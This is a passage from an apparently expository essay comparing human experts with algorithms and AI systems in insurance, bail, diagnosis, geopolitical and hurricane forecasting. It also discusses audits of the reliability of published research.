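Suppose the right premium is $10,000 and five underwriters quote $8,000, $10,000, $12,000, $14,000 and $16,000. In thousands of dollars, their average is 12, so the bias is 2 and its square is 4. The deviations from the average are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and their squares average 8. The identity therefore gives a mean squared error of 4 + 8 = 12. Averaging the squares of the actual errors, −2, 0, 2, 4 and 6, also gives 12.

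Training that removed all the bias would cut the squared error by a third, while a rule that made all five ask for $12,000 would cut it by two thirds. Using the mean of four independent underwriters' quotes would, on average, cut the noise term from 8 to 2 and leave the bias unchanged. If the target is something nobody could fully predict, such as the customer's claims next year, irreducible error adds a third term, which neither training nor averaging reduces.

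Noise is therefore a shortfall that an organisation can reduce without cleverer thinking. A simple formula has no noise, but it can be badly biased, and then it repeats the same mistake on every customer.

### Bail decisions in New York

Most early comparisons involved small samples and simple formulas. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018) covers about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. The judges released about 74% of defendants, and about 15% of those released failed to appear.

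The researchers trained a machine-learning algorithm to predict that risk from the charge and the defendant's record and age. If the algorithm would release someone whom the judge jailed, nobody knows whether that person would have returned to court, a problem that earlier comparisons had often ignored. The judge may have noticed something alarming that isn't in the file, in which case the algorithm's choice would look better than it was.

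They avoided this problem by comparing strict judges with lenient ones. Cases reach judges more or less at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The algorithm then picks out the 10 it rates riskiest among the lenient judge's 90, as if to jail them. That leaves 80 people free, the same number as under the strict judge, and their outcomes are all known because the lenient judge released them. If fewer of them miss court than among the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose the extra 10 to jail better than the strict judge did, which is what the real data showed.

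This method can test only the effect of jailing more defendants, not of releasing more. To estimate the overall gain, Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar files. On that assumption, the algorithm could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed dates. The judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

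As in Goldberg's study, an algorithm trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, which suggests that part of their shortfall comes from noise. Mullainathan, one of the researchers, has written that similar defendants fare very differently before different judges, and that the same judge treats cases differently from day to day.

### Heart attacks in the emergency room

Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a blocked heart artery. The tests are expensive and carry some risk, but a missed blockage can kill. They used an algorithm to estimate each patient's risk of a blockage from the hospital's records, then looked for doctors' decisions that did not match it.

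Again the outcomes were incomplete, since only patients who had a test got a result. For tested patients, the researchers checked whether the test led to treatment, such as a stent to hold the artery open. Tests seldom led to treatment for patients the algorithm rated low-risk, which means many of those tests were wasted. For untested patients, the researchers looked at what happened in the following weeks. Many patients the algorithm rated high-risk had gone home without a test, and they had heart attacks or died at worrying rates.

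Some shifts in the emergency room test more patients than others, and patients do not choose their shift. High-risk patients who happened to arrive on a shift that tested more were less likely to die over the next year, while the extra tests made no clear difference for patients at lower risk. These results are hard to explain if doctors had good private reasons for leaving the high-risk patients untested, such as knowing that a patient was too frail for treatment or that an examination had ruled out a blockage.

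Finding both errors also narrows down the cause. Earning money from each test gives a hospital a reason to test too many people, but not to skip the ones who need it most. Mullainathan and Obermeyer concluded that the doctors were using too simple a picture of risk and giving too much weight to textbook symptoms such as chest pain. A doctor with a few minutes per patient may have to simplify, which could even be a sensible use of limited time, but a computer can process the whole record in under a second without simplifying it.

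### When experience produces skill

Many professionals are very good, so these results do not show that experience is worth little. Klein's colleagues studied neonatal intensive care nurses who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test turned positive. At first the nurses could not say how they knew, but detailed interviews about particular cases brought out a set of signs. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

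Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers disagreed about experts because they had studied different professions. He listed those with good and poor records:

| Experienced people perform well | Experienced people perform poorly |
|---|---|
| Weather forecasters, astronomers | Clinical psychologists, psychiatrists |
| Livestock and soil judges | Court judges, parole officers |
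| Test pilots, chess masters | Personnel selectors, college admissions officers |
| Accountants, insurance analysts | Stockbrokers, intelligence analysts |

Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of his lists. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices but poor at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail.

*Expertise in Decision Making*, by Larrick and Feiler, reports that researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that the quality of expert judgement depends on the task. According to Kahneman and Klein, intuition can be trusted only if the situation contains stable cues to what will happen and the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. A forecaster who predicts rain finds out the next day whether the forecast was right, but an intelligence analyst, in Sotala's example, rarely meets the same problem twice and may never learn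 whether the answer was right.

Misleading feedback is worse than none. A physician in the early twentieth century was known for predicting which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which infected them and made his predictions come true. People can't detect such errors from how confident they feel, because a wrong intuition feels the same as a right one.

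Kahneman and Klein think that algorithms clearly beat people when cues are very reliable, because people's attention occasionally lapses, and when cues are weak, because people have trouble finding them and using them consistently. Most of Grove's studies involved weak cues, and the formulas in them were often wrong too. Formulas can therefore win many comparisons even if each task leaves little room to do better than people.

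Kahneman and Klein also argued that people seldom overlook a cue that is both simple and strong, provided they get good feedback. Machine learning has since found strong cues that specialists had missed. Ryan Poplin and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on photographs of the retina, and it could tell a man's eye from a woman's 97% of the time when shown one of each. Eye doctors had not known that the difference was visible. This doesn't contradict Kahneman and Klein, because eye doctors can see whether a patient is a man or a woman and so had no reason to learn to tell from the retina. But it shows that specialists can look at the same kind of picture every day for years without noticing a strong cue in it.

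Machines also need cues and feedback, but they can get feedback that an individual never receives. An emergency doctor who sends a patient home usually hears nothing more. An algorithm can be trained on hospital records linked to death records, which show what happened to thousands of such patients. Where nobody records the outcome, as with much of an intelligence analyst's work, machines don't have this advantage.

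### What the formula leaves out

Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection to relying on formulas. A formula may give a high probability that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg will make a better prediction. Professionals often notice things that are not in the data, so the question is how often those things improve their decisions.

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) tested this with bail judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could overrule it. About 90% of the judges would have done better to follow the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat it. Some people evidently do notice decisive facts that an algorithm leaves out, and the best human judge may be better than this algorithm, which a comparison with the average judge would not show.

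Professionals may also have aims that a study does not measure. A judge might release a risky defendant who is caring for small children, and a study that counts only missed court dates would record that as an error. Kleinberg and colleagues checked several other aims and found that the algorithm could also reduce rearrests, including those for violent crime, and the share of Black and Hispanic defendants in jail. They could not check aims that nobody had recorded. This objection is weaker for heart attacks, where doctors and patients mostly want the same thing.

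Algorithms that look good on old data can also fail in use. Hundreds of American hospitals installed a program from the medical records software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) checked it against 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The program missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised an alarm in 18% of all stays. Only about one alarm in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

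Later work suggests one reason is that much of the program's apparent skill came from picking up signs in the record that doctors already suspected infection. Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024) counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a test they order when they suspect infection. On those predictions, the program had a 53% chance of ranking a patient who would develop sepsis above one who would not, compared with 50% for guessing.

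Kahneman and Klein list what an algorithm needs, including a measurable outcome, many similar cases and conditions that will not change soon. They also want people to supervise it, but they acknowledge that people become less watchful when a machine makes the decisions.

### Language models and physicians

Earlier algorithms each did one job, such as estimating the risk of sepsis, whereas a language model can read a case history in ordinary prose and suggest any diagnosis. Daniel McDuff and colleagues (2025) gave 302 difficult published cases to a Google model and to 20 clinicians, and asked for up to ten possible diagnoses for each case.

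| Who made the list | Lists that included the right diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 34% |
| Clinicians with internet search and other usual resources | 44% |
| Clinicians with the model | 52% |
| Model alone | 59% |

The model helped the clinicians, but they rejected some of its correct suggestions. Harsha Nori and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft made the task more realistic by having participants ask questions and order tests, each of which had a price. A system built on OpenAI's o3 model got up to 85.5% of 304 cases right, while 21 experienced physicians averaged 20%.

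The test conditions partly explain why the gap was so wide. The physicians worked without colleagues, reference books or search engines, and most were generalists facing cases that a leading journal had published because they were so puzzling. The correct answers came from hospital teams, who had eventually diagnosed these patients. The machine did far better than a generalist working alone, but the experiment did not compare it with a team of specialists who have time and a laboratory.

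The advantage also depends on the task. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2025) asked 92 physicians how they would manage patients, a question that often has no single right answer. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those who could not, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

Doctors who trust a language model too much can perform worse. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians advice from a language model and planted errors in some of it. Physicians given the faulty advice scored 73%, while those given sound advice scored 85%. Patients also have trouble using the models. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) found that language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of test cases. Members of the public who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people who didn't use a model. Many had left out important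 details or ignored good suggestions.

All these models are now out of date, so diagnosis can probably be improved by more than the trials measured. Trials in working clinics have found smaller effects. OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tested a language model that reviewed clinicians' decisions during 39,849 visits in 2025. Physicians who checked a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the model. Patients did not report clearly better recoveries, perhaps because most people who visit such a clinic get better anyway.

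The clearest evidence on patients comes from a different kind of AI, which reads breast X-rays. The Swedish MASAI trial, which reported its main result in 2026, randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to reading in which software decided which scans needed a second radiologist. The main measure was the number of cancers found between screenings, because these include cancers the readers had missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the software also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

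## Forecasting contests and the limits of prediction

Doctors learn what happened to some of their patients, but political experts can go through a whole career without anyone checking their predictions, which are often too vague to check. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) describes how the American psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed about how the Cold War was going, and began to collect predictions that events could prove wrong. By 2003 he had about 28,000, from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living.

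Many of the questions offered three answers, for instance that a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported that the experts did no better on average than someone who gave each answer a probability of one third. Specialists did no better on their own subject than well-read outsiders. Rules that projected recent trends forward did at least as well as the experts, and statistical models did better still. The unpredictability of politics therefore can't fully explain the experts' results, because some of what they missed could have been predicted.

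### The Good Judgment Project

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services, then paid for a larger test. Between 2011 and 2015 it set about 500 questions, such as whether Serbia would officially become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. Five research teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of them, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. Their team won by so much that IARPA dropped the others after two years.

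After the first year, the Project named the best 58 of its 2,800 forecasters superforecasters. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner give their average Brier score for that year as 0.25, against 0.37 for everyone else. Those scores are on a scale from 0 to 2, so for yes-or-no questions they correspond to about 0.125 and 0.185 on the scale used here. The first-year gap overstates the skill of the 58, since some of them must have been lucky. But about 70% of superforecasters kept that status from one year to the next, and their lead grew.

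Over the four years, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than the other volunteers looking 100 days ahead. Anyone forecasting 100 days before an event can use everything known at 300 days, plus 200 more days of news. The other volunteers therefore fell well short of the accuracy that the available information allowed. The result doesn't show how far short the superforecasters fell.

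Some of the difference was teachable. The Project randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. About an hour's training in probability, including advice to start from how often similar events happen, improved accuracy by roughly 10% over the following year. Teams were 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year. Superforecasters improved by about 50% when the Project put them in teams together, but this assignment was not random, so the figure may include the effects of practice and motivation.

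The Project also improved its forecasts after people had made them. If ten people each hold a different piece of evidence and each says 70%, someone who had all ten pieces would be more confident than that. The Project therefore pushed the average forecast $p$ away from 50%, using a formula such as

$$q = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}$$

With $a = 2$, an average of 70% becomes 84%. Tetlock and Gardner report that this adjustment made a crowd of ordinary forecasters competitive with teams of superforecasters, but did little for the teams, whose members had already shared what they knew. The best human benchmark in forecasting is therefore a group that shares information or a crowd whose average is adjusted with a good formula, and a machine that beats one person working alone may still fall short of it.

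Tetlock and colleagues later estimated that about half of the improvement from training, teams and selection came from reducing noise, and the rest from reducing bias and using information better.

### Predicting children's lives

The Fragile Families Challenge gave researchers far more data per case than political forecasters have. It used a long-running study of American children born around 2000, most of them to unmarried parents. Matthew Salganik and colleagues (2020) gave 160 teams data on 4,242 families, with almost 13,000 variables for each, covering birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. The organizers released the outcomes for half the families and held back some of the rest for the final test.

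They scored the entries by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error of the predictions}}{\text{squared error of predicting the average for everyone}}$$

so that 0 is useless and 1 is perfect. The best entries scored about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Many teams used elaborate machine learning. They barely beat a standard regression with four variables that a sociologist had chosen, three describing the mother and one an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The teams also made much the same mistakes, and their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth.

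A low $R^2$ alone doesn't prove that a ceiling exists, but 160 teams using different methods all reached nearly the same accuracy, which is better evidence. A cleverer analyst with the same data would probably have gained little. This evidence applies only to these data, however. About two thousand families are very few for learning which of 13,000 variables matter, and a method with data on a million families might find patterns that these teams could not. Ian Lundberg and colleagues (2024) also interviewed members of 40 of the families and found influences that the surveys had missed, so asking about different things might have helped.

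### A prediction from April 2025

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think geopolitical forecasting has a similar ceiling, and that trained people have nearly reached it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They expected this because forecasts of such events have a high irreducible error, which no forecaster can remove. They admitted that the prediction was hard to make precise because it was unclear how much to allow for small human faults such as poor calibration, where stated probabilities don't match how often things happen.

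When they wrote, AI was well behind. The forecasting website Metaculus runs regular contests between a team of ten paid professionals and a team of the ten best AI programs, or bots. It keeps the professionals' forecasts hidden from the bots. For its spring 2026 contest it chose the bot team by results on other questions, so the bots could not win their places by luck on the questions that counted. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' probabilities, and the bots' score is

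$$100 \times \ln\frac{\text{probability the bots gave to what happened}}{\text{probability the professionals gave to it}}$$

A negative score means the professionals did better. For example, if the professionals gave an event an 80% chance, the bots gave it 65%, and it happened, the bots score about −21.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average for each season in which the two teams met. The last column below converts each average into the probability that would produce the same score on a single yes-or-no question. The conversion is rough because the contests also include numerical and multiple-choice questions.

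| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent where professionals say 80% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 71% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 73% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 67% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 80% |

The professionals had a statistically clear lead over the bots in three of the first four seasons, and the bots were not obviously catching up. Most of the gap then closed in under a year.

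The summer result is a statistical tie, but the data are also compatible with a true lead of five points for either team. Chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 94% of the time, which implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way. Individually, the professionals still looked stronger, since four of the ten beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Adding weaker bots to the bot team lowered its score, and a team of all 274 scored −12.

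The Metaculus Cup is another Metaculus contest, held seasonally and open to people and machines. An AI won it for the first time in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), and AFP reported the next month that AI systems had taken the top two places. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) shows the standings in late August, when a bot called laertes led the best human by 661 points to 621 and AI held five of the top ten places. De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks they are close. He works with an AI forecasting company, though the standings are public.

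Finishing first in a large field depends partly on luck, so the Cup result is weaker evidence of a lead than it appears. The Cup also ranks people individually, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor were thinking particularly of teams.

### Parity with an old score

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs a test called ForecastBench. On its index, someone who always says 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. Harford reports that superforecasters score 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. His description of the scale matches the formula $100 \times (1 - \sqrt{B})$, where $B$ is the Brier score, so the superforecasters' score corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097 and that of ordinary people to about 0.138.

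Harford concludes that people and computers are both much closer to dart-throwing chimpanzees than to perfection. That is true on this scale, but even the best possible forecaster would score only 54 on events that each have a 70% chance. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a score depends on how hard the questions are, so forecasters can only be compared with one another. A score of 69 might be almost the highest possible on these questions or far below it.

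The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, ranked slightly higher than the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites. This comparison also has a weakness. The institute acknowledges that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to adjust statistically because the AI systems answered different questions.

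Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the Project and sells superforecasters' predictions, has an interest in disputing this, but its objections are reasonable. In *Not So Fast*, the company says that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although much of their skill comes from discussion and updating. It also suspects that AI systems rely on market prices. The forecasts of one OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. A system that copies a good human crowd will match its accuracy without having much forecasting skill of its own.

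The prediction of April 2025 has therefore held so far. No contest has shown AI meaningfully ahead of a team of trained people on geopolitical questions. The Metaculus contests mix these with questions on other subjects, such as Tesla's car deliveries and companies' stock-market plans, and nobody has published a large test on elections and wars alone. AI is already ahead on cost and availability. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while an AI can answer far more cheaply and at any time.

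### A shared ceiling or two lines crossing

Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for their prediction, that people are already near the limit of what can be predicted, is harder to test than the prediction itself. Bots should catch up with people whether or not this is true, but they should go on to overtake them only if it is false. The 2026 contests may simply have been held when the two were about level.

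One useful check is whether the tied forecasters agree. On any question, the best possible forecast from a given set of information is a single number. Two forecasters who have both reached the limit with the same information must therefore give the same probability, question after question. If they give different ones, at least one of them is wrong about the chances. If their scores are also level, neither can be at the limit, because averaging their forecasts would beat both. For two forecasts $q_1$ and $q_2$ of the same event,

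$$\text{Brier score of the average} = \text{average of the two Brier scores} - \frac{(q_1 - q_2)^2}{4}$$

Suppose two forecasters each score 0.10 and typically differ by 20 percentage points. The average of their forecasts would score 0.09, so each forecaster's score must be at least 0.01 above the lowest achievable score.

The Metaculus teams did disagree. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus, the professionals scored better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The margin of error implies that the teams' scores typically differed by about 18 points per question, roughly the gap between forecasts of 80% and 67%. This is evidence that at least one team had not reached the limit. But under Metaculus's scoring, averaging forecasts that far apart gains less than half a point per question, so the disagreement shows only a little room for improvement. There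 could be much more, since both teams may share errors that comparing them would not reveal.

Prediction markets provide a similar check. Flahavan, in *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*, describes a 2025 system from the investment firm Bridgewater that was less accurate than prices on busy markets. But combining its forecasts with the prices was more accurate than using the prices alone, so the traders had missed some useful information. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on US interest-rate decisions, and if that is right, it also suggests that traders miss information. In September 2025 the superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s, and the cut happened. That one success is weak evidence, though, because the market also considered the cut very likely.

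Future contests should give a clearer answer if they are larger. Judging by the spread of scores in the two 2026 seasons, Metaculus would need about three to nine times as many questions to have a good chance of detecting a true three-point lead. Running older and newer AI models on the same new questions would also help. If each generation gains less than the last and they all level off near the professionals' scores, a shared ceiling becomes the better explanation, at least for those questions and that information. If the newer models keep improving and outscore the professionals, then the professionals were not near the limit. So far, the change from spring to summer 2026 is too small to distinguish from chance, which is consistent with either explanation.

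Questions that look further ahead would also be informative. The Project found large differences between people at 300 days, while a contest that settles within months may leave little room for anyone to do better. Alexander also suggests testing conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. A government choosing between policies needs such answers, but they are hard to score because only one of the conditions comes true.

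### Hurricanes

Weather forecasting has a well-understood limit, and forecasters have been moving towards it for decades. Tiny errors in measuring today's atmosphere grow over time, which probably rules out useful day-by-day forecasts more than two or three weeks ahead. Peter Bauer and colleagues (2015) found that forecasts three to ten days ahead had gained about one day per decade, so that a six-day forecast was as good as a five-day forecast ten years before. Satellites improved the data and faster computers improved the simulations. An estimate of the irreducible error based on the best forecasts of 1985 would therefore have been much too high.

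AI has recently added to these gains. Conventional models calculate the motion of the air from the laws of physics, while Google DeepMind's hurricane model learned from records of past weather. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) says the model can give an extra day of warning. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that by early September it had predicted that season's storm paths better than any other publicly available model in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. It also beat the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center, by up to 30% for forecasts five days ahead.

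The official forecasters had access to the model, which the centre began using in 2025 (Meszaros 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). They evidently lost some accuracy by giving weight to other models or to their own judgement, much like the clinicians who rejected a language model's correct diagnoses. Meszaros also describes Hurricane Isaias, which struck Florida near Destin in October 2026. Conventional models at first forecast that it would move towards south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model forecast a path towards the Florida Panhandle from the start.

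The model takes its starting picture of the atmosphere from conventional forecasting systems, so its lead comes from getting more out of much the same measurements, not from new instruments. After decades of work, skilled meteorologists with supercomputers had left at least that much room for improvement, even though their forecasts kept getting better and they learned within days whether each one was right.

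AI is less likely to improve political forecasts by the same route. The same physical laws govern the atmosphere every year, and meteorologists have recorded it in detail for generations, whereas coups and elections have few close precedents. People, unlike storms, also react to predictions. Depositors who read that a bank will probably fail may withdraw their money, and a government warned of a coup may arrest the plotters.

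## Audits of published research

A scientist who gets something wrong, unlike a hurricane forecaster, may never find out, because a published finding stands until somebody checks it. Over the past two decades, scientists have checked large samples of published work, and these audits are the main evidence on how far research institutions fall short.

### The 85% estimate

In 2009 Iain Chalmers, who helped found the Cochrane Collaboration to review evidence on medical treatments, and Paul Glasziou, a general practitioner and professor, estimated that 85% of health research spending is *research waste*, meaning that it yields nothing usable for avoidable reasons. Health research receives about $200 billion a year, so the waste would be $170 billion. In *Is 85% of health research really "wasted"?* (2016), Glasziou and Chalmers admitted that they had found the figure hard to believe themselves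 and explained how they had reached it.

They start with 100 research projects. Judging by registered clinical trials, researchers never publish about half of them in full. Of the 50 that appear, half leave out something a reader would need, such as one of the outcomes or a proper description of the treatment. Of the remaining 25, half have a serious design flaw that the researchers could have avoided. The usable share is

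$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.125$$

so 87.5 projects in 100 are wasted, which they rounded down to 85.

Multiplying the three halves assumes that the faults are independent. The reporting figure covers only published studies, so it already accounts for any link between reporting and publication. But design and reporting may be linked, because careful researchers may do both well. Of 100 projects, 25 would be usable if every well-reported study were also well designed, and none would be usable if no well-reported study were well designed. So if the three halves are right, the waste is between 75% and 100%, however the faults are related.

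The assumption that a faulty study is worth nothing matters more. Doctors can learn something from a trial whose report omits a side effect, and even an unpublished trial may have persuaded a company to drop a useless drug. If each fault halves a study's value instead of destroying it, each of the three stages preserves 75% of the value on average. Then 0.75³, or 42%, of the value survives and 58% is wasted. But some flawed studies are worse than nothing because they lead doctors to choose the wrong treatment.

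The evidence behind the estimate comes mainly from clinical trials, but the $170 billion covers all health research. The estimate also leaves out money spent on questions not worth asking. It is good evidence that most clinical trials have at least one serious and avoidable fault, but the exact percentage wasted depends on how much a faulty study is worth, which nobody has measured.

Publishing the lost trials and completing the poor reports could recover at most 43% of the waste, based on Glasziou and Chalmers's own figures, though they suggest it might recover up to 75%. Half of the 100 projects have design flaws that cannot be repaired afterwards, so at most 50 could be usable. Since 12.5 already are, that would rescue up to 37.5 of the 87.5 wasted projects. This would still quadruple the number of usable studies without new experiments, but it would need to be done soon. If data disappear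 at 7% a year, a rate Glasziou and Chalmers cite, about half are gone after ten years.

### Trials at risk of bias

In *Tolerating bad health research*, Pirosca, Shiely and colleagues (2022) audited randomized trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. They took 96 recent Cochrane reviews, which covered 1,659 trials, and used the reviewers' ratings of how likely each trial's methods were to bias its result. Of the 1,640 trials with a rating, 62% were at high risk of bias, 8% were at low risk, and the risk for the other 30% was unclear. More than 220,000 people had taken part in the high-risk trials, which cost between £726 million and £8 billion.

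A trial is rated high-risk if it does badly in any one area, such as random allocation or the handling of missing data. Most of the reviews rated six areas. If trials had an independent 15% chance of a bad mark in each area, 62% would be rated high-risk. A trial with one weakness gets the same label as a trial with six, and the label means only that the result might be biased.

Pirosca and colleagues conclude that 88% of trial spending is wasted, which is close to the older estimate of 85%, but the two figures measure different things. The 85% estimate counts half of the studies as lost because they were never published, whereas every trial in this audit had been included in a review. The 88% figure also combines participants in trials at high risk of bias with those in trials whose risk is unclear, and a trial's risk may be unclear only because its report is incomplete.

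Some of the faults would have been easy to avoid. In an earlier study of 142 high-risk trials, the most common problem was that researchers had left some patients out of the analysis, which they could have prevented at little cost. Others are harder to fix, such as patients knowing which treatment they are receiving, which is usually unavoidable with treatments like physiotherapy. The same study estimated that easy changes at the design stage would have made important improvements to 42% of trials with a risk of bias. If that holds for the high-risk trials here, about a quarter of all trials had an important weakness that a statistician could easily have corrected beforehand.

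There are signs of improvement. *Tolerating bad health research (part 2)* (Daly, Treweek and colleagues, 2025) found as many bad trials as before, but more good ones.

### Repeating social science

The largest audit so far is SCORE, a project that the US defence research agency DARPA began funding in 2019. It brought together 865 researchers, who drew claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in fields such as economics, psychology and education. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarizes three kinds of test:

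| Test | What the checkers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Ran the same analysis on the same data | 54% of 143 papers matched precisely, 74% at least approximately |
| Robustness | Ran other reasonable analyses on the same data | 74% of reanalyses reached the original conclusion |
| Replication | Asked the same question with new data | 49% of 164 papers held up |

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) counted a replication as successful when the new result was statistically significant and followed the original pattern. By that standard, 151 of 274 claims (55%) replicated. Some papers contributed several claims, and counting each paper once lowers the rate to 49.3%.

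The share of papers that succeeded ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across the 13 definitions of success that Tyner and colleagues tried. The highest figure comes from pooling the old and new data and counting a paper as a success if the combined effect is statistically significant, so a strong original result can outweigh a failed replication. The strictest test requires the original effect to fall within the replication's margin of error. A real effect can fail that test if the original study exaggerated its size.

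The original studies often overestimated effects. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications, so the typical effect accounted for about 6% of the variation at first and 1% in the replications. Some decline was to be expected, because the team chose only positive results to repeat, and studies that overestimate an effect are more likely to produce a positive result. Nearly all the replications were large enough to detect an effect of the original size, but a study with 545 observations, the median for the replications, would detect a true correlation of 0.10 only about 65% of the time. Some of the failed replications therefore probably involved real effects that are much smaller than the first study suggested.

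Reproducing a result should be easier than replicating it, since it needs no new data. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, counted a result as approximately reproduced if the numbers came within 15% of the original. The main obstacle was getting the data, which the original researchers made available for only 24% of 600 papers. When they shared both data and code, 91% of papers reproduced at least approximately, compared with 38% when the checkers had to rebuild the data from public sources. Sharing was far more common in political science and economics, where several leading journals require it, than in education, where the team obtained data for about 3% of papers.

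Even with the right data, the answer can depend on who does the analysis. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts reanalysed each of 100 claims, one per study, using whatever methods they thought best. Only 34% of their results were very close to the original result. About a quarter of the analyses found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found an effect in the opposite direction. A reader who sees only one published analysis cannot tell how much another would have differed.

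### Predicting which findings hold up

DARPA originally wanted a quick way to tell which studies to trust. Adam Russell, who ran the programme, imagined something like a credit score for science, according to The New York Times (2026). SCORE therefore asked people and machines to predict the results of the replications. One group of people discussed the claims in a structured way and another traded on a prediction market. Their best predictions were right 76% and 78% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

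Much of the unreliability was therefore detectable before anyone repeated the studies, even though the papers had passed peer review. Three automated systems did worse, and none was consistently effective. Work on them began in 2019, long before AI matched professional forecasters on world events, so their poor results are weak evidence about what current models could do.

### Laboratory biology

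Results in biology have not replicated any better than results in the social sciences, even though biologists can control their experiments more tightly. In the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, researchers repeated 50 experiments on animals and human cells and reproduced fewer than half of the results.

A Brazilian project chose experiments that used three common methods: a cell survival test, a measurement of gene activity, and a maze that measures anxiety in rodents. *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* reports that 56 laboratories carried out 143 replications. An independent committee excluded a third of these as invalid before the team assessed the results. Without this step, some original scientists would have been blamed for the replicators' mistakes. Between 15% and 45% of the experiments held up, depending on which of five criteria the team applied.

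The original effects were typically 60% larger than those in the replications, and the scatter in the original measurements was 60% smaller. The ratio of effect to scatter was therefore about four times as high in the original papers (1.6 ÷ 0.4), which suggests that the laboratories had, knowingly or not, published their neatest data.

These percentages can't rank biology against social science, because the projects used different criteria and chose their experiments differently.

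### How many positive findings should be true?

Perfect replication would not be a sensible target. Scientists who tested only ideas they were already sure of would rarely be wrong, but they would also learn very little. John Ioannidis made a simple calculation about this famous in 2005, in a paper called *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. If $h$ is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, then

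$$\text{share of positive findings that are true} = \frac{h \times \text{power}}{h \times \text{power} + (1-h) \times \text{false alarm rate}}$$

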